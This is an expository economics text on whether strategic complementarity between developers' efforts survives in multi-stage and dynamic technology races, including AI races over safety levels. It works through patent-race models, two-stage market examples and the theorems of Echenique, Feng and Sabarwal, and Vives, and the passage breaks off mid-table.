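# Whether strategic complementarity survives in multi-stage and dynamic technology races

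## Strategic complementarity in a one-shot race

A technology race is a contest in which several developers work toward the same invention and the first to succeed takes most of the reward. Economists began modeling such races in the late 1970s, with firms competing for a patent, and researchers have since built similar models of competition between developers of artificial intelligence. In all these models, each developer chooses its effort given the effort of its rivals. Their efforts are strategic complements if a developer has more reason to increase its effort when a rival does, and strategic substitutes if it has less reason.

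Whether developers' choices are strategic complements or substitutes matters a good deal for policy. Suppose a government pays one of two developers to slow down. If their choices are complements, the other developer slows down too and the government gets more than it paid for, whereas if they are substitutes, the other speeds up and undoes part of the effect. When each developer chooses only once, a few lines of algebra are usually enough to show which case holds. But actual races run for years, and developers accumulate knowledge, watch and respond to each other's progress, and sometimes overtake each other. Any of this can weaken or reverse a complementarity that holds within a single round. Economists have theorems that extend complementarity to long games, but these require extra conditions that a race may not meet. It is therefore unclear how much of the one-shot advice about AI safety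 holds in a long race, and the easiest way to approach the question is to start with the one-shot race.

### Increasing differences and supermodular games

Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985) coined the term "strategic complements" for games in which best responses slope upward, as Milgrom and Roberts (1990) note in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*. A best response is the action that pays a player most, given what the others do. Best responses slope upward when payoffs have increasing differences, which means that the gain from raising one variable grows with the level of another.

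In a simple example, two laboratories each choose between a normal programme and a crash programme. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both run normal programmes and 1 if both run crash programmes. If only one runs a crash programme, it gets 3 and its rival gets 0. Switching from normal to crash therefore lowers a laboratory's payoff by 1 (from 4 to 3) when its rival runs a normal programme and raises it by 1 (from 0 to 1) when its rival runs a crash programme. The gain from choosing the higher action, crash, is larger when the rival also chooses it, so the payoffs have increasing differences.

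For smooth payoffs, the test for strategic complementarity is that the cross partial derivative, the rate at which the marginal payoff of one's own action changes with the rival's action, is not negative. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, gives a short argument for this test. At an interior optimum, the marginal payoff of one's own action is zero. Differentiating that condition shows that the slope of the best response equals minus the cross partial, divided by the second derivative in one's own action. That second derivative is negative when returns diminish, so the slope has the same sign as the cross partial.

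A game is supermodular if every player's payoff has increasing differences in own and rivals' actions and, where an action has several components (staff and equipment, say), between those components too. An equilibrium is a set of actions from which no player gains by departing alone. Supermodular games always have a lowest and a highest equilibrium, called the extremal equilibria, and any others lie between them. In the laboratory game, both sides run normal programmes in the lowest equilibrium and crash programmes in the highest. If the two extremal equilibria coincide, the equilibrium is unique, and players who keep adjusting to one another end up there.

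Whether the highest or lowest equilibrium is better depends on the sign of the spillovers, that is, on whether a rival's higher action raises or lowers one's own payoff. The survey *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) points out that with positive spillovers, the highest equilibrium is best for everyone. Spillovers in a race are usually negative, so by the same reasoning the lowest equilibrium is best. Both laboratories would rather earn 4 than 1, but they may still get stuck at 1 because neither wants to be the only one running a normal programme.

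The theory is attractive for policy because its comparative statics show how equilibria move when something outside the players' control changes. If a change raises the gain from a higher action, the lowest and highest equilibria both rise or stay where they are. For example, a payment of 1.5 to each laboratory that runs a crash programme eliminates the quiet equilibrium, since a laboratory would then earn 4.5 by defecting from it and 4 by staying. There is also a multiplier, because each player's response to the change raises the others' best responses, which in turn raise its own. Vives shows that in a symmetric game the full effect at a stable equilibrium is the direct effect divided by one minus the slope of the best response, so with a slope of one half the full effect is double the direct one. None of this requires the analyst to know the exact payoffs, only the sign of certain differences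 between them.

The conclusions depend on what counts as a "higher" action. Milgrom and Roberts describe a multi-period arms race that is supermodular when one orders strategies by the stock of weapons held in each period, but not when one orders them by each period's new investment. A two-player game of strategic substitutes also becomes supermodular if one reverses the order of one player's actions. All the theorems then apply, but "both equilibria rise" now means that one player does more and the other less, so the result is a poor basis for a policy meant to make both players do less.

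Taking the logarithm of a positive payoff does not change how a player ranks its options, so it does not change the player's best response. It is therefore enough for the logarithm of the payoff to have increasing differences, in which case the payoff is called log-supermodular. Milgrom and Roberts mention a patent race from Reinganum (1981) as an example, in which the payoffs have increasing differences only after taking logarithms.

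### What a one-shot race leaves out

The vocabulary of games that unfold over time is easier to explain with an example. Two publishers are each producing a ten-chapter textbook, and a school board will adopt whichever comes out first. Each month, a publisher can have its authors write one chapter, or two with overtime.

The state is the result of past play that still matters, here the number of chapters each publisher has finished. The stage payoff is what a publisher earns or loses in the current month, here mostly the overtime bill. The continuation value is the discounted profit a publisher expects from the next month on, given the state. If one publisher has finished six chapters and the other four, the leader has a higher continuation value even if their overtime bills this month are identical.

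A publisher follows an open-loop strategy if it fixes a calendar in January, such as two chapters a month until March and one a month after that, and keeps to it whatever the other publisher does. A Markov strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "pay for overtime only when level or one chapter behind". A pair of such rules is a Markov perfect equilibrium if each is optimal against the other from every state, including states the two publishers never expect to reach. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this concept for a race between two AI firms, where the state consists of both firms' capabilities and the current level of safety knowledge.

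An extra chapter in January can change what the rival does in March if both publishers follow rules, but not if they follow calendars. A publisher in a race played by rules may therefore pay for overtime to discourage the rival, or hold back to avoid provoking it, and neither motive exists in a one-shot race.

### The patent race of Lee and Wilde, and Loury's variant

Lee and Wilde (1980) modelled a race that takes time but involves only one choice. Each firm picks a rate of spending x and pays it for as long as the race lasts. This spending gives the firm a hazard rate h(x), the probability per unit of time that it makes the breakthrough, given that nobody has made it yet. The firm's rivals have a total hazard rate of a, the winner collects a prize V, and every firm discounts the future at rate r. The race is memoryless, so a firm that has spent for five years without success is no closer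 to the invention than when it started. Because the state stays the same until the race ends, the best spending rate does too. Fudenberg and Koh therefore place this model, along with Loury's (1979) earlier one, among those that rest on a single investment choice.

While the race runs, the firm expects to earn h(x)V − x per unit of time. The chance that the race is still running falls at rate h(x) + a, and discounting shrinks the value of later earnings at rate r. Adding up over all future time gives the payoff

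(h(x)V − x) / (h(x) + a + r).

The logarithm of the payoff is log(h(x)V − x) − log(h(x) + a + r). Its derivative with respect to a is −1/(h(x) + a + r). The derivative of that with respect to x is h′(x)/(h(x) + a + r)², which is positive because more spending raises the hazard. The log payoff therefore has increasing differences in x and a, so spending rates in this race are strategic complements.

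A numerical example shows why the logarithm is needed. Let h be the square root of x, let V = 3, and write b for a + r. At b = 1, a firm that raises its hazard from 0.2 to 0.4 raises its payoff from 0.467 to 0.743, a gain of 0.276. At b = 2, the same increase in hazard raises its payoff from 0.255 to 0.433, a gain of 0.179. The gain is smaller when rivals are more active, so the original payoffs do not have increasing differences. But the ratio of the two payoffs rises from 1.59 to 1.70, and the ratio is sufficient for choosing the best action.

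In this example, a firm's best hazard is −b + √(b² + 3b), which equals 0.82 at b = 0.5, 1.00 at b = 1 and 1.24 at b = 3. A firm that makes the breakthrough collects V but gives up W, the value to it of still being in the race. Its effective prize is therefore V − W, and the optimum satisfies h′(x)(V − W) = 1. More active rivals lower W (from 1.35 to 1.00 to 0.51 in the three cases), which raises the effective prize and so the best hazard. W is a very simple continuation value, because nothing the firm does today changes what the race will be worth tomorrow if nobody has won.

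The multiplier also appears here. With r = 0.1, two such firms each choose a hazard of 1.03 in equilibrium. If the prize rises from 3 to 4, a firm that takes its rival's hazard as fixed would raise its own to 1.28. Once both firms have adjusted to each other, each chooses 1.36.

Now change one thing. In Loury's race a firm pays x as a lump sum at the start and owes nothing afterwards, so its payoff is h(x)V/(h(x) + a + r) − x. The marginal return to spending is h′(x)V(a + r)/(h(x) + a + r)² − 1, and its derivative with respect to a is

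h′(x)V(h(x) − a − r) / (h(x) + a + r)³.

A firm's spending response to rivals has the same sign as h(x) − a − r, so it is positive only if the firm's own hazard, h(x), exceeds the rivals' total hazard, a, plus the discount rate, r. No firm meets this condition in a symmetric race, because even a single rival has a hazard as large as the firm's own. With the same square-root technology and prize, the best responses are as follows.

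| Rivals' hazard plus discount rate (b) | Best hazard with a running cost (Lee and Wilde) | Best hazard with a lump-sum cost (Loury) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 0.39 |

The running-cost column rises throughout, while the lump-sum column rises until b is about 0.61 and then falls. They differ because a fast rival ends a running-cost race early, which reduces what a firm can expect to spend and partly makes up for its lower chance of winning. With a lump sum, the firm's spending doesn't depend on how long the race lasts, so a fast rival only changes the odds. A firm that was likely to win spends more to defend its position, and a firm that was likely to lose spends less.

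Vives lists patent races among the games with strategic complementarities. This is true of Lee and Wilde's version and, in logarithms, of Reinganum's, but not of all patent races. A developer whose main expense is salaries resembles the firms in Lee and Wilde's race, while one that must build an expensive plant before starting work is more like the firms in Loury's. So even in a memoryless race, strategic complementarity depends on whether costs are ongoing or up front, a distinction few policy arguments mention.

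### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race to the precipice

The formal argument that competition erodes AI safety goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that was later published in *AI and Society* (2016). In this model, developers choose how careful to be rather than how much to spend.

Each of n teams has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while one with e = 1 values it no more than a disaster. Capabilities are drawn uniformly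 at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and reducing precautions gains a team little.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and let Δ be the best team's lead over the second best. The leader wants to win with as much safety as possible. If the second team has safety s₂ and ties go to the leader, the leader stays in front as long as its own safety is no more than s₂ + Δ. Its best response is therefore s₂ + Δ, which rises one for one with the rival's safety up to the maximum of 1.

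To overtake a leader with safety s₁, the second team must set its own safety just below s₁ − Δ, which gives it about that probability of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s₁. Overtaking is better when s₁ − Δ > (1 − e)s₁, which simplifies to s₁ > Δ/e. The leader can therefore keep its safety at the value Armstrong and colleagues report, Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller, without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

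With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's equilibrium safety is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles its safety to 0.4. Starting from complete safety, the second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. The leader would then cut slightly to get back in front, and the second team would cut again. Armstrong and colleagues describe this process and suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium this way, though they calculate it directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the same mechanism, in which firms cut safety to improve their chance of winning and so encourage their competitors to do the same.

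Within the model, the one-for-one complementarity holds only while the race is close. A leader with a lead greater than e is already completely safe and ignores its rival. A second team that has given up on winning does not care about its own safety level, because nobody will ever use its AI.

The risk of disaster also depends on what teams know about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, if no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses safety μ/(en), and the probability of disaster is 50% under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. It is 67% if each team knows only its own capability or if every team knows all capabilities. With five teams, these figures rise to 80% and 83%. With two teams and enmity of one half, the probability is zero when no team knows any capability, 56% with private knowledge and 42% with public knowledge. In every case, disaster is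 least likely when no team knows any capability. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when knowledge is private and μ is high, because a careless low-capability team is then less likely to win.

### Speed against safety in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also model the trade-off between speed and safety. Their firms divide a limited budget between the two as they race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work. Shifting money from safety to speed brings AGI sooner and improves a firm's chance of being first, but raises the risk of catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh classify this model, like that of Armstrong and colleagues, as a static game in which firms decide only once.

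Splitting the same industry resources among more firms shifts a larger share of them to speed and raises the risk that AGI is catastrophic once it arrives. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firms only if their number is below a critical level. Above that level, they race even though the expected value is negative. A summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Extra resources always bring AGI forward. When there are few firms, they can also make AGI safer, because a better-funded firm can increase both safety and speed, but above the same critical level they increase the risk. A blanket restriction on computing power therefore would not obviously improve safety.

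The summary's most direct result on complementarity is that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A publicly funded project that puts safety before speed would also make private developers more cautious.

### The policy conclusions

Three pieces of advice come out of this reasoning.

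1. Help one developer to be safer, and the others will follow. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the mechanism in its bad direction: a company that trims its precautions moves up in the expected ranking, pushes the others down, and so gives them a reason to trim theirs. Run in reverse, it recommends subsidies, shared safety research or a cautious public competitor. In the race of Armstrong and colleagues it matters a great deal whom one helps. Keep the lead of 0.2 and full enmity, so that the leader starts at 0.2 and the second team at 0. A rule that holds the second team to at least 0.3 lets the leader go up to 0.5. A rule that holds only the leader to 0.3 hands victory to the second team, at a safety level just under 0.1. The second team has indeed become safer in response, exactly as complementarity implies, and the probability of disaster has gone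 from 80% to 90%.

2. A unilateral slowdown is matched. This contradicts a common worry, which Fudenberg and Koh describe as an obstacle to the slowdown that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for in September 2026: each firm may reason that a rival will press ahead if it slows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the opposite, provided the commitment is credible. Lee and Wilde's race agrees with them on the direction, but the match is far from complete, since a fall in b from 3 to 1 lowers a firm's best hazard only from 1.24 to 1.00. In Loury's race the same fall raises it from 0.39 to 0.59, and the worriers are right.

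3. A wider lead buys safety. The leader's safety is Δ/e, so doubling the lead doubles the safety until it reaches its maximum. This is an argument for protecting a careful front-runner, and for mergers among the teams closest behind it. It relies on the lead being a matter of luck, as it is in the model, where capabilities are random draws that no team can improve. Where developers can work for their lead, the safety and the prize that come with it are also reasons for everyone to fight over it.

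## Why complementarity within a stage need not extend to the whole game

A laboratory that launches a crash programme this year changes its position next year, when it may have more capability and less money. If the programme provokes its rival, it changes the rival's position too. Each choice in a long race therefore affects both current and later payoffs. Efforts can be strategic complements in their effect on this year's payoff and still be substitutes once later payoffs are included.

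### Today's payoff plus tomorrow's

Let a be the players' actions today, ω the current state and u_i player i's stage payoff. The actions and the current state determine tomorrow's state, ω′, where player i's continuation value in equilibrium is V_i(ω′). With a discount factor δ, player i chooses today's action to maximise

u_i(a, ω) + δV_i(ω′).

Watanabe and Yamashita (2017), in *Existence of a Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Markov Games with Strategic Complementarities*, write the objective this way, averaging V_i over the possible next states if the transition is random. Each period then becomes a one-shot game, and if that game is supermodular, every theorem about one-shot supermodular games applies to it. But Watanabe and Yamashita warn that complementarity in every stage may not carry over to the whole game, and that further assumptions are necessary.

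To see why, suppose each player's action adds one for one to its own stock of capability and leaves the rival's stock alone. The cross partial of the objective in the two players' actions is then

∂²u_i/∂a_i∂a_j + δ ∂²V_i/∂ω_i∂ω_j.

The first term is the complementarity within the stage. The second term depends on whether an extra unit of capability tomorrow is worth more or less to a player whose rival is also more capable. Since V_i reflects how both players will behave in all later periods, this term can have either sign, whatever the sign of the first. If it is negative and outweighs the first, today's actions are strategic substitutes.

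Take the two laboratories that choose between a normal and a crash programme, and give them a future. If both run normal programmes, each expects another 3 later on. A laboratory that runs the only crash programme gains a lead and expects 5, while its rival, which still has its staff and savings, expects 2. If both run crash programmes, neither gains a lead, both run out of money, and each expects 0. (These later payoffs are already discounted.)

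| Own programme | Rival's programme | Payoff this year | Payoff later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Crash | Normal | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Normal | Crash | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash | Crash | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A laboratory that considers only this year's payoff wants a crash programme if and only if its rival has one. Once it also considers the second period, it wants one only if its rival does not have one. A government that pays one laboratory to stay with a normal programme therefore gives the other a reason to start a crash programme.

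Adding up cross partials works only if the payoffs themselves have increasing differences. Some games are complementary in a weaker, ordinal sense, which concerns only how players rank their actions, and Vives and Vravosinos note that ordinal conditions need not survive addition. Neither need log-supermodularity, on which the complementarity in Lee and Wilde's patent race rests. In the square-root example of that race, a firm that raised its hazard gained 0.276 against less active rivals and 0.179 against more active ones. Now suppose the extra effort also lowers the firm's later profits by 0.2, whatever its rivals do. This new term has a cross partial of zero, but it reduces the net gain to 0.076 against less active rivals and −0.021 against more active ones, so the firm makes the extra effort only against less active rivals.

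Loury's version of the race reverses for the same reason. The expected prize is log-supermodular by itself, but subtracting the lump sum removes that property.

### Cutting costs before setting prices

The later payoffs in the laboratory example were assumed, but a two-stage market shows how ordinary competition can produce a reversal.

Two firms each decide whether to invest in cutting their unit cost c_i from 2 to 1. They then see each other's costs and set prices p_i. Firm i sells 10 − p_i + 0.5p_j units, so its profit before the cost of the investment is (p_i − c_i)(10 − p_i + 0.5p_j), and its best price is 5 + c_i/2 + p_j/4. Each firm raises its price by a quarter of any increase in its rival's, so prices are strategic complements.

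Solving the two firms' equations together gives firm i's profit margin:

p_i − c_i = 20/3 − 7c_i/15 + 2c_j/15.

At the best price, the number of units sold equals the margin, so profit is the margin squared.

| Own cost | Rival's cost | Own price | Rival's price | Own sales | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 6.00 | 36.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 7.47 | 7.87 | 6.47 | 41.82 |
| 2 | 1 | 7.87 | 7.47 | 5.87 | 34.42 |
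| 1 | 1 | 7.33 | 7.33 | 6.33 | 40.11 |

A firm gains 5.82 from cutting its cost if its rival's cost is 2, and 5.69 if its rival's cost is 1. The investments are therefore strategic substitutes. If the investment costs 5.75, a firm wants to make it only if its rival does not, so exactly one firm invests in any pure-strategy equilibrium. Paying that firm to give up its investment would lead the other to invest instead.

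A lower unit cost saves money on every unit sold, so a cost cut is worth more to a firm that sells more. When a rival cuts its cost, it charges less and takes customers away, which makes the firm's own cost cut less valuable. The complementarity in prices does not offset this effect. When a firm cuts its cost and lowers its price, its rival lowers its price too, which reduces the firm's gain by one fifteenth. The marginal gain from a cost cut is therefore 14/15 of the firm's sales. Each unit by which the rival cuts its cost reduces those sales by 2/15, so the cross partial is −(14/15)(2/15) = −28/225, or about −0.12.

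Prices remain complements and cost cuts remain substitutes if one replaces the 0.5 in the demand function with any number between 0 and 1. If the number lies between −1 and 0, as it might for printers and ink, both signs reverse, so prices become substitutes and cost cuts become complements. In this family of markets, the sign within the second stage is always the opposite of the sign in the first.

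Vives's sufficient conditions for complementarity to survive include increasing differences between every pair of variables in the two stages, which this market fails to satisfy. If a higher price counts as the higher action, the condition fails for a firm's cost cut and its own price, because a lower cost reduces the firm's most profitable price. If a lower price counts as the higher action, that pair satisfies the condition, but the firm's cost cut and its rival's price cut do not, because the rival's price cut reduces the number of units on which the firm saves.

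### Leaky research followed by competition in quantities

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presents a model in which the reversal goes the other way. Two firms first choose how much research to do, x_i and x_j, and then how much to produce. The market price is a − bQ, where Q is total output. Firm i's unit cost is A − x_i − s·x_j, where the spillover s, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the rival's cost reduction that firm i gets for free. Research costs firm i γx_i²/2.

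Quantities are strategic substitutes here. An extra unit from the rival lowers the price, which makes it less worthwhile for firm i to produce more, and the cross partial of profit in the two quantities is −b. In the equilibrium of the second stage, firm i produces

q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − s)x_i + (2s − 1)x_j] / (3b)

and earns b·q_i² − γx_i²/2. Differentiating this profit with respect to both firms' research gives

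(2/9b)(2 − s)(2s − 1).

Because s is less than 1, the sign depends only on 2s − 1. Research is a strategic substitute if less than half of it leaks, and a strategic complement if more than half does. For example, let a − A = 9 and b = 1, and compare what a firm gains from cutting its costs by 1, before subtracting the cost of the research.

| Spillover s | Gain if the rival does no research | Gain if the rival also cuts costs by 1 |
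|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.44 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.8 | 2.56 | 2.72 |

The threshold is one half because a firm's output in this market responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's. When the rival does one unit of research, firm i's cost falls by s, which raises firm i's output, and the rival's cost falls by 1, which lowers firm i's output. The two effects cancel at s = 1/2. Above that level, the rival's research increases firm i's output, so firm i's own cost reductions apply to more units.

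In this example, the decomposition also gains terms because research changes the rival's stock as well as the firm's own. If one measures the state by how far each firm's cost has fallen, the cross partial of the continuation value is −4/(9b) for any s, which by itself would make the firms' research efforts substitutes. But leaked research lowers both costs, so the effect of one firm's research on the other's incentive also depends on the second derivative of the continuation value in each cost. These second derivatives contribute the 10s in the full expression, [−4(1 + s²) + 10s]/(9b), which factors into the formula above. The research efforts are complements only when 10s exceeds 4(1 + s²).

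The factor 2s − 1 also determines whether a rival's research raises or lowers a firm's profit. In this model, research efforts are complements exactly when each firm's research benefits the other, so the laboratories' one-shot predicament, in which efforts are complements but each side's effort harms the other, cannot arise.

It also explains what happens when the firms choose their research jointly but still compete in quantities. If research costs 2x² (that is, γ = 4) and s is 0.8, each firm does 0.68 units of research when they choose separately and 1.10 when they choose jointly. If s is 0, the figures are 1.13 and 0.53. A joint research agreement would speed up research when s is 0.8 and slow it down when s is 0.

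In an erratum of the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) expect spillovers to be larger for generic research than for applied development, and larger for research on standardised products than for research on differentiated ones. The same two firms' efforts might therefore be complements in basic research and substitutes in product development, so classifying all their research effort as one or the other could mislead a regulator.

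The sign of the strategic interaction sometimes stays the same from one stage to the next. Vives and Vravosinos describe a duopoly with uncertain demand, in which firms first buy information about demand and then compete. Purchases of information are complements if the competition that follows is supermodular, and substitutes if it has decreasing differences. To predict how firms invest in the first stage, one has to know both what the investment does and how firms compete in the second.

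### Complementarity between complete plans

All the calculations so far work backwards from the last stage. One could instead treat a player's entire plan, which specifies what the player will do in every contingency, as a single action. One plan is higher than another if its action is at least as high in every contingency. If plans were complementary under this ordering, the theory of supermodular games would apply directly to the whole game.

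Echenique (2004) investigated this approach in *Extensive-form games and strategic complementarities*. An extensive-form game specifies who moves when and what they know when they move. A subgame is the rest of the game from a point where everyone knows what has happened so far. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of plans that form an equilibrium in every subgame, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out. Markov perfect equilibria are a special case.

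*Strategic Complements in Two Stage, 2x2 Games* (Feng and Sabarwal, 2020) restates Echenique's definition, under which an extensive-form game has strategic complementarities if payoffs meet two ordinal conditions in every subgame.

1. The single-crossing property concerns the rival's plan. If switching to a higher plan pays against one plan of the rival, it must also pay against any higher plan of the rival. If the switch makes no difference against the first plan, it must at least do no harm against the higher one.

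2. Quasisupermodularity concerns the player's own plan. If one set of upward changes to the plan pays by itself, it must still pay after the player has made other upward changes.

Echenique proved that any game of this kind has a subgame-perfect equilibrium and that these equilibria form a complete lattice. There is therefore a highest and a lowest equilibrium, and any group of equilibria has a smallest equilibrium above it and a largest one below it. He proved this by constructing a mapping whose fixed points are the subgame-perfect equilibria, which extends the well-known result for one-shot games to these equilibria.

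Few games qualify, and Echenique himself calls those that do "a very restrictive class of games". Feng and Sabarwal report that he gives several examples of games that intuitively should have strategic complementarities but do not fit the definition. He also gives simple games that cannot be made to fit it. One-shot games qualify much more easily. Vives and Vravosinos point out that an analyst who already knows the equilibria can usually find some ordering of the actions under which a one-shot game has strategic complementarities.

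### Why the conditions fail so easily

Feng and Sabarwal give an example of the problem in which two firms each choose between an existing technology and an expensive new one. After seeing the other's choice, each firm decides whether to produce a low or a high output. The new technology and the high output count as the higher actions.

In the first stage, each firm earns 3 if both keep the old technology and loses 4 if both adopt the new one. If only one adopts, it loses 3 and the other earns 1. The second-stage payoffs depend on which firms adopted. For instance, if only the rival adopted and the rival now chooses a low output, the other firm earns 13 from a high output and 5 from a low one.

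Suppose the rival adopts the new technology and always produces a low output. A firm that keeps the old technology and produces a low output earns 1 + 5 = 6. Changing its plan to a high output in this contingency raises its earnings to 1 + 13 = 14. If the firm first makes another upward change by adopting the new technology itself, it earns −4 + 8 = 4 with a low output. Planning a high output for the contingency in which it has kept the old technology and its rival has not then adds nothing, because that contingency can no longer occur. The gain from the same upward change has fallen from 8 to 0, which violates quasisupermodularity.

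The problem arises even with ordinary payoffs. In any game with several stages, a different first move makes some later contingencies impossible, and an action planned for an impossible contingency does not affect the firm's payoff. Quasisupermodularity therefore rules out any gain from a higher output in the contingency where only the rival has adopted. The single-crossing property rules out any loss. Planning a higher output for that contingency makes no difference when the rival keeps the old technology, because the contingency cannot then occur. The property then requires that the higher output do no harm when the rival adopts and the contingency does occur. The firm must therefore be indifferent between the two outputs. A similar argument applies when only the firm itself has adopted.

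Feng and Sabarwal prove this for all games with two players, two stages and two actions per player in each stage. Under Echenique's conditions, each player must be indifferent between its actions in two of the four second-stage subgames, those that follow unequal first moves. In a race, these would be the situations in which one developer has pulled ahead. A theory of racing has most to explain there, but the definition requires that neither developer prefer one action to the other. With three players, each must be indifferent in six of the eight second-stage subgames.

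### Feng and Sabarwal's reply

A two-stage game of this size has 16 possible outcomes, so 32 payoffs describe it completely, 16 for each player. The games that satisfy Echenique's conditions have measure zero in the space of these payoffs, so even a tiny change in payoffs will usually take a game out of the set. The set still has measure zero if we add the games that meet the corresponding conditions for strategic substitutes.

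But the two ordinal conditions on payoffs serve only to make a player's best response rise with its rival's plan. Feng and Sabarwal therefore define strategic complements by this property of best responses, and the set of games that have it has infinite measure. If best responses also rise within each second-stage subgame, Echenique's lattice theorem still holds, because its proof uses only increasing best responses. The contrast between the two definitions arises only in games with stages, since in one-shot games with two players and two actions, the set of games that satisfy the payoff conditions also has infinite measure.

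The technology example is one of these games. Each firm's best response is to keep the old technology whatever the rival does, then produce a low output if the rival has also kept it and a high output if the rival has adopted the new one. The game has two subgame-perfect equilibria, and in both the firms keep the old technology and produce low outputs. The equilibria differ only in what the firms would do if both had adopted the new technology, which never happens. So a highest and a lowest equilibrium exist, as the theorem implies, but an observer could not tell them apart.

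Infinite measure is also a weaker result than it sounds. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change how they compare, so any set of games defined by strict payoff comparisons has infinite measure if it contains even one game. Feng and Sabarwal derive demanding comparisons. Apart from ties, a player has increasing best responses only if, for each first move of the rival, some combination of a first move and a later action meets two requirements.

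1. The later action is better than the alternative in the same subgame, whatever the rival does there.

2. Its worst result is better than the best result the player could get after the other first move.

The later action must also be low if the rival's first move is low, and high if that move is high. A player who meets these requirements responds to its rival's first move but never needs to respond to the rival's plans for the second stage.

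If one draws all 32 payoffs independently from the same continuous distribution, a given combination meets both requirements with probability 1/24. Three pairs of combinations, one for each first move of the rival, are consistent with increasing best responses, so a player has increasing best responses with probability 3/24², or 1 in 192. Both players have them in about 1 game in 37,000. Real games are not random draws, and some may well have the right structure, but the technology example shows that a small change in payoffs can remove it. When only one firm adopts and both then produce high outputs, the adopter earns 19 in the second stage. If that payoff were 21, a firm whose rival always produces a high output would adopt the new technology if the rival did not (for a total of 18 instead of 17) but keep the old one if the rival adopted (for 15 instead of 13), so a higher plan by the rival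 would lead to a lower first move by the firm.

Vives and Vravosinos rightly call the class of games with increasing best responses significantly richer than Echenique's, since his has no volume. But Feng and Sabarwal's characterisation covers only the smallest two-stage games, and they describe the general problem as intractable. For longer games, Vives and Vravosinos cite a result by Mensch (2020) on games in which players have private information. Supermodular payoffs and independent information guarantee an equilibrium in monotone strategies when the game has one stage, but do not guarantee even monotone best responses when it has three or more.

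Studying races, however, does not require complementarity between complete plans. A regulator who pays a developer to slow down this year wants to know how the developer's rival will respond this year, given how both are likely to behave afterwards. Echenique's negative result does not settle that question, because it also concerns plans for contingencies that would never arise in equilibrium. Working backwards from the last stage replaces those plans with equilibrium behaviour, so one need only check the sign of the cross partial of the stage payoff plus the discounted continuation value.

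## Conditions that preserve complementarity over a fixed number of stages

Nobody can observe a continuation value, so its cross partial is hard to check directly. It would be easier to infer whether complementarity lasts from the final stage back to the first by looking only at the stage payoff and how actions change the state. *Strategic complementarity in multi-stage games* (Vives, 2009) nearly makes this possible for games that end after a known number of stages, but one of its conditions concerns the equilibrium itself.

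### Vives's theorem

The theorem in *Strategic complementarity in multi-stage games* has four assumptions.

1. Each player's stage payoff has increasing differences in every pair of variables, including pairs that combine an action with a state.

2. The law of motion, which is the rule that turns today's actions and state into tomorrow's state, is increasing and supermodular.

3. The equilibrium of each stage is continuous and supermodular in the state. An extra unit of one player's capability therefore raises equilibrium actions by more when the other player is more capable.

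4. Payoffs, the law of motion and the equilibrium satisfy convexity conditions.

For the two-stage case, Vives and Vravosinos also require each player's payoff to increase with the rivals' actions. Spillovers must therefore be positive, which they usually aren't in a race.

Under these conditions, each player's value function has increasing differences in the players' states, so complementarity carries over to the preceding stage. Equilibrium actions in every period also rise with the state. An earlier version of the article, *Strategic Complementarities in Multi-Stage Games* (Vives, 2006), specifies that the value functions are those of extremal Markov perfect equilibria, so the theorem does not cover any equilibria between them.

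### Working back from the last stage

The last stage is a one-shot supermodular game in which a higher state raises the gain from a higher action. Its lowest and highest equilibria therefore rise with the state, which gives the second conclusion for this stage.

The first conclusion takes more work. Let k_i be player i's part of the state and a*(k) the equilibrium actions. Player i's value in the last stage is V_i(k) = u_i(a*(k), k), and with two players its derivative in k_i is

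∂V_i/∂k_i = ∂u_i/∂k_i + (∂u_i/∂a_j)(∂a_j*/∂k_i).

More capability affects player i both directly and by changing the rival's action. It has no first-order effect through player i's own action, because that action is already optimal. Differentiating again with respect to the rival's state k_j gives a sum of seven terms.

| Term | Meaning | Why it is not negative |
|---|---|---|
| ∂²u_i/∂k_i∂k_j | The rival's state directly changes the value of one's own | Complementarity in every pair |
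| (∂²u_i/∂k_i∂a_i)(∂a_i*/∂k_j) | The rival's state raises one's own action, which makes one's own state more valuable | Complementarity in every pair, and actions that rise with the state |
| (∂²u_i/∂k_i∂a_j)(∂a_j*/∂k_j) | The rival's state raises the rival's action, which makes one's own state more valuable | The same |
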